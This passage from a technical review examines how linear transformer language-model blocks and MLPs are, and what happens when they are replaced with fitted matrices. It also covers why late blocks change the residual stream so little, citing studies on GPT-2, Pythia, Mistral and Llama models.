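The choice of text does not explain these jumps. Whipp's profiles kept their shape on *Moby-Dick* and the book of mathematical puzzles, where a block's value changed by only 0.03 to 0.07 on average. Fitting and testing on different stretches of the Wikipedia text gave an average standard deviation of 0.024 per block. Neighbouring blocks often differ by far more than either amount. However, all three texts are English prose, so the profiles might change more on computer code or other languages.

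Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than set by the architecture. The main evidence is that GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but block 1 scores 0.95 in one and 0.45 in the other. This rules out those three features as the explanation, but the designs differ in other ways. In Pythia, attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input, while GPT-2's MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. The two models also encode word order differently. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* suggests that these differences probably explain why replacing an MLP with a matrix harms Pythia more than GPT-2. Training one design several times from different random starting weights would show how much of the profile is learned.

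*How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) reported linear fits to MLPs before either study. It covered every MLP in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions. The fits used almost 900,000 tokens, so overfitting was not a concern. They left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, with some variation across layers, and Mickus and his co-authors concluded that BERT makes real use of its nonlinearity. None of BERT's MLPs came close to the near-perfect scores of some blocks in Whipp's models.

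### Peaks that may come from massive activations

For six of those near-perfect scores, Whipp found that almost all the predictable variance lies in at most about six directions. These scores come from blocks 1 and 2 of GPT-2 and blocks 3 and 11 of both Pythia and llama. In Pythia and llama, block 3 is early and block 11 is the last. This resembles the pattern Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in larger models, where an early MLP writes massive activations and a late sublayer cancels them.

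A matrix could predict these values well even though the MLP computes them in a nonlinear way. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that the MLP's output in an affected dimension is roughly

c (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and c is a large constant. A square is not linear. But a few tokens point strongly along s and the rest hardly do, so the data consist of two clusters, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

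Whipp links the peaks to unusually large features but did not check for this cycle of writing and cancelling, so the explanation is a guess. If it is right, we can learn little from the peaks about how the MLPs treat ordinary tokens, and the remaining scores are a better guide. In Pythia, those after block 0 rise from 0.45 to 0.86 with one small drop. In llama, they rise from 0.37 at block 5 to 0.56 at block 10. But in GPT-2, they fall from 0.65 at block 3 to 0.22 at block 8 before recovering. Scores may rise modestly in the later MLPs of some models, but two small models are weak evidence for this.

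### What the matrix misses

Whipp also tested whether the part that the matrix misses has a simple form. An obvious candidate is a product of two features, such as a neuron that responds only when a word is both a noun and part of a quotation. Whipp kept the best matrix fixed and added 16 trainable terms of the form

(a · x)(b · x) c

where a and b are directions in the input and c is a direction in the output.

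Adding the product terms raised R-squared by a median of less than 0.01 across the 36 MLPs, and by 0.13 at most. The improvement was almost uncorrelated with the share of variance the matrix left unexplained (correlation 0.004). For example, the product terms recovered 0.4 percentage points of the variance in llama's block 4, where the matrix misses 61%, but 7.8 points in block 1, where it misses 53%.

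This is surprising for llama, because each hidden unit in its MLPs computes two numbers from the input, passes one through a curved function and multiplies it by the other. But each MLP has 3,072 hidden units, so if many contribute a little, 16 products could recover only a small part of their combined effect. Whipp acknowledges that more products might do better, and describes the remainder as either higher-order or distributed.

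A second experiment makes it more likely that the computation is spread over many units. Whipp trained small networks with 768 hidden units, a quarter of the original number, to imitate single MLPs. Such a network can represent more than simple products, yet for llama's block 1 it raised R-squared only from 0.40 to 0.48. Limited training data may also have kept the score low.

### Why GPT-2 gets two different answers

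For the same small GPT-2, Salfati reports scores of about 0.95 throughout, while Whipp's MLP scores fall as low as 0.22. Both results can be correct because Salfati predicted the block's whole update, including the attention output, and Whipp predicted only what the MLP adds. Salfati's score, unlike Whipp's, also rises when the prediction reproduces the average update.

In block 8, Whipp's matrix misses 78% of the variance in the MLP's output, while Salfati's misses only about 5% of the squared length of the whole update. Unless errors in predicting attention happen to cancel errors in predicting the MLP, a rough calculation puts the MLP's variance at no more than 6% (0.05/0.78) of the update's squared length. Attention and the average would have to account for the other 94%.

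That is possible if a few dimensions dominate the update. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in GPT-2, always at the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any large values written there should be easy to predict. A large average update would have the same effect. Either would hide an MLP whose response to ordinary tokens is far from linear.

GPT-2's flat profile may be an artifact too. Salfati restricted each prediction to the main directions of the update, keeping just enough of them to hold 95% of the update's squared length. No fit can therefore score much above 0.95 unless the last direction kept accounts for a large share of that squared length. GPT-2's scores are at this limit, so they cannot show which of its blocks are the most linear.

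Overfitting explains little of the disagreement. With 768 inputs and 8,192 tokens, scoring the fit on its training text would raise a true value of 0.22 to only about 0.29. The direct way to reconcile the two studies is to fit GPT-2's attention, MLPs and whole blocks on the same tokens after subtracting the averages.

### Could attention produce Mistral's gradient?

A fit that uses only each token's own vector cannot predict information that attention brings from other tokens. If attention supplies most of the early updates and little of the later ones, the fit's R-squared will rise with depth even if the MLPs stay equally nonlinear. Neither study tests this explanation, so it is an inference.

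Let a be attention's share of the variance in a block's update. If the attention output and the MLP output vary independently, the score for the whole block is

R² = a Rₐ² + (1 − a) Rₘ²

where Rₐ² and Rₘ² are the scores for the two sublayers. Suppose that these are 0.10 and 0.65 at every depth. Mistral's first four scores would then follow if attention's share fell from 88% at block 0 to 36%, 13% and 2% at blocks 5, 15 and 25. The true sublayer scores are unknown, and surely vary, but the example shows that a rising R-squared does not require more linear MLPs.

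Erdogan and colleagues provide some indirect support. They ranked Mistral's attention sublayers by how suitable they looked for linear replacement, and all 16 in the second half of the stack ranked above all 16 in the first half. Blocks 0 to 3 came last. The ranking for Llama 3.1 8B split into the same two halves. In the 80-block Llama 3.1 70B, late sublayers again ranked highest and those in blocks 0, 1 and 2 lowest.

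However, the replacement matrices were fitted to the attention output alone, while the ranking score also includes the residual stream. A small attention output therefore scores well whether or not it is linear. Ranking the sublayers by the cosine between input and output gives nearly the same order. The rankings suggest that late attention changes the stream little, but the gradient depends on the size of the attention output relative to the MLP's output, and the MLP's output might shrink as well.

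Attention also probably doesn't explain why R-squared jumps to 0.93 in the last block, block 31. The attention sublayer in Mistral's block 25 ranks as the easiest of all to replace, yet the whole block's R-squared is only 0.638.

Massive activations are again a candidate. In Llama 3 8B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP in the last block cancels the huge values. They do not list Mistral 7B, but it has massive activations too. If its last block cancels them, the update contains very large values that a matrix can predict easily. Suppose that these make up 80% of the update's squared length and that the rest is as predictable as the update of block 25. The score would be

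0.80 + 0.20 × 0.638 = 0.93

which matches the reported figure. The share could not be much larger. The matrix with which Salfati replaced block 31 has a rank of 773, and this is probably the number of directions needed to hold 95% of the update's squared length. If one or two directions had held that much by themselves, the rank would have been 1 or 2. Leaving out the tokens with massive activations would show whether the last block is still exceptional.

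### Larger and newer models

Evidence on larger models is either indirect or covers only a few blocks. Whipp fitted a matrix to each of two MLPs in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, and got R-squared values of only 0.04 to 0.07. For the median output dimension, R-squared was −0.02 in the early block and −0.21 in the deep one, so the matrix did worse than guessing that dimension's average would have.

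Overfitting may explain some of this, because it lowers scores on held-out text. If Whipp trained these fits on 12,000 tokens, as in the survey of the small models, a matrix that could score at most 0.20 would score roughly 0.04, and a completely unpredictable dimension would score about −0.21. Overfitting lowers the small models' scores much less because they have fewer inputs. Even a score of 0.20 would make TinyLlama's MLPs strongly nonlinear, but two blocks are too few to show a trend with depth, and Whipp treats them only as a rough indication.

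Other studies replace a block or an MLP with a matrix and measure how much worse the model performs. The drop in performance depends on how much the model relies on the replaced part, so it is not a substitute for R-squared. In Pythia-2.8B, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* reports large drops for the MLPs at both ends of the stack and small drops for those in blocks 7 to 15. This pattern is closer to the U shape seen when blocks are removed than to a steady change with depth.

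Muhtar and colleagues replaced whole blocks in the models they had trained, and counted a block as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. This threshold is high, because for a model with a perplexity of 13.5, a 10% increase in loss raises perplexity by about 30%.

| Blocks in the model | Effective blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 16 | 13 | 81% |
| 24 | 15 | 63% |
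| 32 | 18 | 56% |

(The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares, 75% for the 12-block model and 53% for the 32-block one, without explaining the difference.) Deeper models thus have more blocks that a matrix can replace with a moderate loss of performance. If most of these were late blocks, the result would fit the idea that blocks become more linear with depth, but the counts do not include their positions. Replacing a block can also do little harm simply because its update is small.

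*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers the clearest sign of early nonlinearity in a recent model. It compares an MLP's average output with its output for the average input. The two are equal for any linear map, so a gap indicates curvature. In Llama-3.2-3B, many of the average inputs in early layers fall where the MLP curves sharply, and nearly all the error in predicting the model's average vectors comes from the MLP at layer 1. In GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3-14B, no single layer dominates, and the error builds up gradually across layers. Llama 2 7B also produces its massive activations at layer 1, by squaring part of the input. If Llama-3.2-3B does the same, its sharpest nonlinearity may come from how it handles a few special tokens rather than from a general phase of feature construction.

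## Can a nearly linear block be replaced by a single matrix?

A single matrix can often replace a nearly linear block if the rest of the model is left intact. Replacing Mistral 7B's last block this way, or most of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs one at a time, raises perplexity fairly little. Replacing several blocks, each with its own matrix, does much more harm, though usually less than deleting them. How well a matrix fits an MLP is also a poor predictor of how much harm the replacement will do.

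### Mistral's last block

R-squared measures how closely a matrix approximates a block. To find out whether the approximation is good enough, an experimenter has to run the model with the matrix in the block's place. When Salfati replaced block 31 of Mistral 7B with a matrix of rank 773, perplexity on held-out text rose by 1.71.

That is less than the 3.05 from skipping only the block's MLP or the 4.51 from replacing the MLP's output with its average, so the matrix must reproduce something useful that varies from token to token. Salfati does not report the result of skipping the whole block, so it is unclear how much of the damage the matrix prevents.

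However, the replacement raised Mistral's perplexity by 15% if the baseline was 11.32, the normal value Salfati gives in another experiment. Deleting a middle block of GPT-2 Medium outright raises its perplexity by only 5 to 6.5%. The test also used only 16 samples, while Salfati recommends at least 1,000 before deploying a compressed model.

### A close fit can still be costly

Whipp replaced single MLPs with their best-fitting matrices, without any retraining, and found little relation between the fit and the damage.

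| MLP | R-squared | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| TinyLlama, two blocks | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

The models' different starting perplexities, about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama-160m, do not explain the contrast. Replacing block 0's MLP with a matrix increases the loss by about 1.05 in llama-160m and 0.04 in GPT-2, although the matrix fits llama's MLP better. Replacing the llama MLP also raised perplexity by 72 on *Moby-Dick*, so the result does not depend on Wikipedia text.

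One reason for the mismatch is that R-squared is a proportion of variance, so a high score can still leave a large error if the MLP's output varies a lot. An R-squared of 0.96 with a variance of 100 leaves an average squared error of 4, while an R-squared of 0.25 with a variance of 1 leaves 0.75.

The direction of the error matters too. Whipp added 16 products of features to the matrix for llama's block 0, which raised R-squared by only 0.002. This removed about 5% of the remaining squared error but nearly a third of the rise in loss, so perplexity rose by 43 instead of 76. The later blocks evidently depend on a small part of the output's variance. Whipp thinks early MLPs are critical because the residual stream is sensitive to small early errors, but GPT-2's block 0 shows that this sensitivity varies greatly between models.

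TinyLlama shows the opposite mismatch. A matrix with an R-squared of 0.04 predicts hardly more than the MLP's average output, yet perplexity rose only from 19.8 to between 22.7 and 24.9. This suggests that the model can work without most of what either MLP computes, not that either MLP is linear. Skipping the same MLPs would help distinguish these explanations, because a matrix that does no better than a skip has captured nothing useful.

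### MLPs in six models

Peter Balogh ran the same test on more models in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitting each matrix on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table lists the MLPs whose replacement raised perplexity least and most.

| Model | MLPs tested | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (block 8) | 12.3% (block 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (block 5) | 3.7% (block 31) |
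| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (block 5) | 118% (block 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (block 12) | 29% (block 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (block 6) | 32% (block 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (block 10) | 513% (block 0) |

The sweep of GPT-2 Medium leaves out block 0, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. In GPT-2 Large, replacing block 0's MLP raises perplexity by only 1.8%, while in Pythia-2.8B it makes perplexity six times as high. Balogh writes that every model has middle MLPs whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but none of the middle MLPs tested in Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B met that threshold. Some in the blocks that Balogh skipped might.

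Balogh and Whipp both tested Pythia-160M, and their results agree for the MLP in block 2 but not for the one in block 0. For block 2, Balogh's 118% increase is about 53 points, and Whipp reports 56. For block 0, Balogh's 16.9% increase is about 8 points, but Whipp reports 52. They used different samples and fitting procedures, but it is unclear why these would matter so much more for block 0. The effect of replacing that block's MLP will remain uncertain until someone repeats the measurement.

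### Using the matrix for only some tokens

Replacing an MLP with a matrix usually does little harm at most tokens and a lot at a few, so Balogh trained a small gate to send each token through one or the other. The simplest gate, which has 1,025 parameters in GPT-2 Medium, uses the matrix when a weighted sum of the MLP's inputs passes a threshold. To train it, Balogh ran each token through both the matrix and the MLP, then labelled the half of the tokens for which the matrix did the least harm. Larger gates brought no consistent benefit.

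In the GPT-2 models, gates used the matrix instead of the MLP for 25 to 56% of tokens and raised perplexity by less than 1%. But when given one token that needed the MLP and one that did not, a gate ranked them correctly only 54 to 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. At block 23, a gate given only the information added by context was almost as accurate as one given the whole input (60.5% against 60.9%), while one given only the token's embedding was 56.7% accurate.

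Even a gate that chose tokens at random would do well by this standard. Replacing one of the MLPs in blocks 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium with a matrix for every token raises perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5%, so replacing it for a random 40% of tokens should raise perplexity by only about 0.6 to 1%. The trained gates can do better than random choice, but the increase is small mostly because these MLPs' nonlinearity matters little on average.

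At four of the 23 blocks, the gated model had lower perplexity than the original, and Balogh suggests that the full MLP was overfitting. The largest improvement was 0.1%, measured on 12,000 tokens with the best of four gate designs chosen for each block, so some of these gains could easily be chance. Balogh estimates that using all the gates together would save 21% of the model's computation, but has not measured the speed.

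### Why several replacements fail

Salfati also replaced five blocks one after another. R-squared fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Salfati attributes both changes to accumulated error and shifted inputs.

A short calculation shows how errors accumulate. Suppose that a matrix Aₖ and a constant bₖ replace the update of each block in a run. Let eₖ be the difference between the altered stream and the original one as they enter block k, and let rₖ be the error that the fitted map makes on the original input. Then

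eₖ₊₁ = (I + Aₖ)eₖ + rₖ

Each replacement matrix transforms the error it receives and adds its own. If five replacements each add an error of length 1 and leave earlier errors unchanged, the combined error has length 5 when the errors all point the same way and about 2.2 when they are all at right angles to each other.

The other cause is that a linear fit is reliable only for inputs like those it was fitted to. The best straight line for x² between 0 and 1 is x − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6 in that range. At x = 2, it gives 1.83 instead of 4. Replacing one block changes what the next block receives, so a matrix fitted to the next block's normal inputs may no longer approximate it well. Later blocks that were not replaced also receive unfamiliar inputs, as they do after a deletion.

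It's hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because Salfati does not name the model or the blocks. In GPT-2, where Salfati's R-squared is about 0.95 at every depth, a fall to 0.60 would point to shifted inputs. In Mistral, block 25 scores only 0.638 before any replacement, so the fit could have fallen because the blocks replaced later were less linear. How serious the rise in perplexity is also depends on the model. An increase of 151 would multiply Mistral's perplexity by about 14, but GPT-2's, which starts at 47, by about 4.

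### One matrix for a whole run

An experimenter can avoid the chain of errors by fitting a single matrix to the combined effect of several blocks. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, did this without any retraining. They chose the run across which the stream's direction changed least, much as Gromov and colleagues did, and deleted it. To make up for the loss, they multiplied the output of the last MLP before the run by a matrix T. If block i is the last one before a run of n blocks, they chose T so that

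yᵢ + T · MLP(Norm(yᵢ)) ≈ xᵢ₊ₙ₊₁

where yᵢ is the stream after block i's attention and xᵢ₊ₙ₊₁ is the original stream after the run. An MLP already ends with a matrix multiplication, so T merges into its existing weights and the model needs no extra ones.

They tested several kinds of matrix in Llama 3 8B Instruct with eight of its 32 blocks deleted:

| What makes up for the run | Average accuracy | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
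|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing deleted | 70% | 3.1 |
| Nothing | 58% | 2,217 |
| Rotation or reflection | 60% | 701 |
| Separate rescaling of each dimension | 62% | 89 |
| Any matrix, least-squares fit | 62% | 21 |
| Any matrix, fitted by cosine | 63% | 16 |

The best matrix prevents about three quarters of the rise in loss that deletion causes. Rescaling each dimension prevents about half, and Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that restoring the scale matters much more than rotating the vectors. But even with the best matrix, perplexity is five times that of the original model. Accuracy doesn't reflect most of this damage, which is also true after ordinary deletion.

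These results qualify Salfati's advice to use a linear approximation for no more than one block. Unlike Salfati, Shopkhoev and colleagues fitted their matrix to the original stream as it was after the whole eight-block run, so no intermediate errors could build up. Their result doesn't show that the eight blocks were linear, because they deliberately picked a run that changed the stream's direction little, and the model kept 58% accuracy with no matrix.

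The method reduced accuracy less in larger models. With a quarter of the blocks removed, Llama 3.2 1B kept 88% of its original accuracy and Llama 3 70B kept 97%. Accuracy also depended on the text used for fitting. For Llama 3 8B, a least-squares matrix fitted to instructions and answers preserved 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 80% for one fitted to web pages.

Erdogan and colleagues replaced blocks, each with its own matrix, and compared this with deleting the same number of blocks. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, where guessing would score about 34%.

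| Blocks affected | Mistral 7B, deleted | Mistral 7B, replaced | Llama 3.1 8B, deleted | Llama 3.1 8B, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 65.5% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 59.4% | 40.2% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 37.3% | 49.4% | 43.9% | 50.4% |

Replacing blocks with matrices preserves more accuracy than deleting blocks in every case, by as much as 19 points, but accuracy still falls steeply. Some of the advantage may come from the choice of blocks, since the deletion method ranks them by cosine similarity and the replacement method ranks them by canonical correlations.

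Replacing only the attention sublayers with matrices does far less harm than replacing whole blocks. But deleting a few attention sublayers also does little harm, so the matrices clearly help only when many are removed. In a version of Llama 3.1 70B that originally scored 76.0%, deleting 54 of the 80 attention sublayers reduced accuracy to 48.3%, while replacing 54 reduced it to 65.4%.

### Averages and small adapters

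Something smaller than a full matrix may be enough to replace some blocks. Siddiqui and colleagues compared adding back a removed block's average update with training a low-rank adapter, a linear map whose output is confined to a few directions. At rank 8, an adapter for a 7B model has about 65,000 weights. They trained adapters to reproduce the block's output, to predict the next token, or to match the full model's predictions.

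The average update did about as well as the adapter in Llama 2 7B and better in Mistral 7B. Neither changed the number of deletions at which MMLU scores collapsed. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the adapters overfitted their training text. They trained each adapter separately but then used several together, so the adapters may also have done worse because their inputs differed from those in training. An average update is the same whatever the input, so changes earlier in the stack don't affect it. Retraining the adapters together would test whether the changed inputs mattered.

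Razzhigaev and colleagues had already tried replacing the blocks with the highest linearity scores. They fitted matrices to these blocks, then trained the matrices further to imitate the original blocks on simple children's stories. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less than when they removed the blocks, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the matrices from that of the extra training. If they used their usual score, which includes the residual stream, many of the chosen blocks may have been easy to replace because their updates were small rather than linear.

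### Can removing nonlinearity improve a model?

Balogh reports that a single matrix can replace a nearly linear block. Balogh replaced MLPs in GPT-2 Medium with frozen matrices, one after another, starting from block 12 and working outwards. After each replacement, Balogh trained the rest of the model for 50 steps on Wikipedia text.

| MLPs replaced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 |
| 1 | 24.79 |
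| 2 | 24.65 |
| 3 | 25.13 |
| 4 | 25.97 |
| 5 | 27.17 |
| 6 | 28.47 |
| 8 | 32.78 |
| 12 | 46.71 |

With five of the 24 MLPs replaced, perplexity was the same as in the original model. Brief training can therefore make up for several replacements, at least on this kind of text. Balogh goes further and concludes that the middle MLPs were harmful, because perplexity fell when the first few were replaced. But only the altered models had been trained on Wikipedia text. GPT-2's original training data included none, so even brief training on it could help a lot.

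In a longer experiment, Balogh replaced the MLPs in blocks 10 to 13 and trained the rest of the model on much more Wikipedia text, then separately fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 Medium as a control.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Four MLPs replaced, no training | +17.9% |
| Four MLPs replaced, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four MLPs replaced, further training | −13.5% |
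| All MLPs kept, fine-tuned | −14.8% |
| Four MLPs gated, fine-tuned | −17.3% |

The model that kept all its MLPs improved more than the one with four MLPs replaced by matrices. The apparent benefit of removing nonlinearity therefore came from the fine-tuning, and the replacement itself made the result slightly worse.

Only the gated version beat the control. Its advantage is not evidence that the original MLPs were harmful, because it still used them for about a third of the computation in those blocks. It also received 3,000 steps of gate training after the first 2,000. Balogh says the control had the same compute budget but does not report its number of training steps, so the extra training could explain some of the 2.5-point advantage.

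The model with the replacements also remained worse on other text after the 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, was 38.6% higher than the original model's. Balogh attributes this to specialising in Wikipedia text, but perplexity was already 36.7% higher before any fine-tuning. The matrices, which Balogh had fitted to Wikipedia text, are a more likely cause.

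Whipp used a stricter control for single MLPs. After replacing an MLP with a matrix, Whipp trained only the matrix for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, then gave the original MLP the same training. The table shows the change in perplexity from the untouched model.

| MLP | Matrix, untrained | Matrix, healed | Original MLP, same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | +0.77 | −6.92 | −20.70 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | +4.70 | +2.02 | −20.39 |
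| llama-160m, block 1 | +16.21 | −5.64 | −16.01 |

After healing, the matrix in block 1 is almost 7 points better than the untouched GPT-2 but nearly 14 points worse than the equally trained MLP. The matrix and the MLP differed by only 0.77 before training, so most of the gap comes from what they learned during it. GPT-2's original MLP has eight times as many weights as the matrix and so can learn more about the new text. Whipp therefore uses the damage before healing to judge how faithfully a matrix imitates an MLP, and the gap afterwards to measure the MLP's extra capacity to learn.

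## Why do later blocks change the residual stream so little?

In most current models, late blocks change the residual stream proportionally less than early blocks do, except for the last few. This is partly because the stream's norm grows as blocks add to it. Training also affects the pattern, and two models with the same design and loss can depend on their late blocks to very different degrees. A small update can still be useful. In Llama 3.1 70B, late blocks hardly affect what the model computes for later tokens, but they matter for predicting the next token.

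### A growing stream

Suppose every block adds an update of length 1 and the updates are uncorrelated, so roughly at right angles to one another. If we ignore the embedding, the stream's length after k blocks is about √k, by Pythagoras' theorem. The next update is therefore about 1/√k times as long as the stream.

| Blocks so far | Length of the stream | Relative size of the next update | Turn in direction | Block Influence |
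|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 27° | 0.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 14° | 0.03 |
| 64 | 8 | 1/8 | 7° | 0.008 |

Block Influence falls by a factor of about 14 between the first row and the last, although every block adds the same amount. Pruning methods that rank blocks by this score will therefore tend to remove late ones, even if all blocks are equally active.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, explains why updates of equal size are a reasonable starting point. Pre-normalisation gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so a network with fresh random weights produces updates of about the same size at every depth. The original transformer instead normalised the stream itself after each addition, which reset its length and kept the relative update constant. In the deep networks of MLP blocks that Everett tested, a constant relative update made the output depend on the input through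 only a few independent directions, and many of the networks failed to train. Shrinking relative updates avoid this problem because a block that makes only a small change to the stream loses little of the information in it.

Training can partly offset the growth of the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a block needs an update about √k long to overwrite what the stream already holds. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, discourages large updates. However, each normalisation has a learned gain, a multiplier for every dimension, that can enlarge the updates. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found that the gains before the MLPs grow with depth across 16 trained models from nine families. Csordás and colleagues found that the updates in Llama 3.1 70B grow, but more slowly than the stream.

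### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth wastes nearly half of a modern model's blocks. Their best evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models that differ only in where they normalise. With pre-normalisation, the deep blocks produced similar vectors, and removing almost any block after the first did little harm. With normalisation after each addition, the early blocks produced similar vectors and could be removed with little harm, while the deep blocks were critical. BERT-Large, which also normalises after each addition, showed the same pattern. The placement of normalisation therefore affects which blocks a model depends on.

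Sun, Song and colleagues explain this using the Jacobian of a whole block, I + Jₖ, where I is the identity and Jₖ comes from the block's update. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, so a given change to a longer stream alters the sublayers' input less. If the stream becomes ten times as long and nothing else changes, Jₖ becomes a tenth as large. As the stream grows, the block's Jacobian therefore approaches the identity. They plotted the Jacobians of Llama 2 7B and found that they look more like the identity in deeper blocks.

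The mathematical argument is weaker than the experiment. The theorem says that gradients stay bounded in a very deep model, and hence that deep blocks are nearly identity maps, if the stream's variance σ² grows exponentially. But in the authors' own formula, each block multiplies the variance by roughly

1 + 1/σ

This factor approaches 1 as σ grows, so exponential growth cannot continue and is only a loose upper limit. Starting from a variance of 1, the formula gives a variance of about 1,000 after 64 blocks, so the variance grows roughly with the square of depth.

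A Jacobian near the identity also doesn't make a block useless. Imagine a block that reads only the direction of the stream and adds a different vector for each direction. Once the stream is long, a small nudge hardly changes its direction, so the block's Jacobian is close to I. Yet two tokens whose vectors point in different directions still receive entirely different updates. (Being near the identity is also a separate property from being nearly linear.)

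### Scaling down the normalised input

The remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues propose is called LayerNorm Scaling. It multiplies the normalised input of the ℓ-th block by 1/√ℓ, counting from 1, so the fourth block receives half the usual input and the 64th an eighth. In their 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance of the last block's output at about 25 instead of 175. Perplexity also fell in every language model they tested:

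| Model | Training tokens | Standard | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| Llama-style, 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| Llama-style, 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| Llama-style, 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model with the OLMo design, the loss after 20 billion tokens fell from 2.69 to 2.50. That is a large improvement, but the run was very short for a model this size, at about three tokens per parameter.

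Scaled initialisation, an older technique that gives some of the weights smaller starting values in deeper models, provides some of the same benefit. Used alone, it reduced the 250M model's perplexity to 20.98. Combining it with LayerNorm Scaling gave 20.79, worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone, so Sun, Song and colleagues recommend dropping scaled initialisation.

It is less clear that the remedy works by making late blocks count for more. At the start of training, it should do the opposite. If each update shrinks in proportion to its input, the squared length of the stream after 64 blocks is

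1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.74

The next update is then about 1/18 as long as the stream, compared with 1/8 without scaling. Late blocks can therefore gain influence only through the training that follows. Sun, Song and colleagues found such a gain in their 130M model, where removing deep blocks did more harm with scaling than without.

Later tests of larger models do not confirm it. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion. LayerNorm Scaling slightly improved the smaller model but not the larger one, and both relied less on their late blocks than the standard versions did. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for each method and did find a clear gain at 1.3 billion parameters, with perplexity on LAMBADA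 falling from 21.0 to 16.7. But when they held the width fixed and added blocks, models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse once they had more than 96. LayerNorm Scaling often lowers loss, but probably not for the reason its inventors gave.

### Late blocks in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks, on ten GSM8K problems and divided the length of each block's update by the length of the residual stream entering it. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the blocks, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few blocks.

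The 1/√k rule doesn't explain that drop, because around block 40 it predicts a decline of only about 1% per block. In the first half, where the ratio barely declined, the updates must have grown nearly as fast as the stream. The sharp change in the middle must therefore be something the model learned.

The direction of the updates changes at the same place. Csordás and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream it is added to. A negative value suggests that the block is erasing something already in the stream, a positive value suggests that it is strengthening something there, and a value near zero suggests that it is writing something new. The similarity was near zero for the first block, mostly positive for the next stretch, and largely negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle, it switched abruptly to positive. These interpretations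 are approximate, because a block that erases one feature and strengthens another could score zero, and new information written in the same update would not show up in the score.

They then skipped one block at a time and recorded how much each later block's update changed relative to its normal size. For each pair of blocks, they kept the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that averaging would not hide a rare but important dependence. Skipping a block in the first half often changed later updates a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier block did. The late blocks are therefore important to the prediction, but their updates mostly don't depend on one another.

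To separate a block's effect on later tokens from its effect on the current one, Csordás and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment. They skipped a block only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position. Blocks in the second half, apart from a few near the very top, now had almost no effect on computation at the later positions. They also affected predictions there much less than the early blocks did.

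Some of this decline follows from the architecture. A block's update at one token can reach later tokens only through the attention of higher blocks. The last block has none above it, so skipping it at earlier tokens cannot affect later ones. But the middle block of Llama 3.1 70B has about 40 attention sublayers above it, so the sharp change there reflects how the model uses its attention. Late blocks can still influence the rest of an answer indirectly, because they help choose the next token, which then becomes input to every later step.

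The logit lens supports the same division of labour. Its predictions start to converge on the model's final predictions at about the depth where the updates shrink and change sign. The model seems mainly to gather and combine information before that depth, and mainly to adjust next-token probabilities after it.

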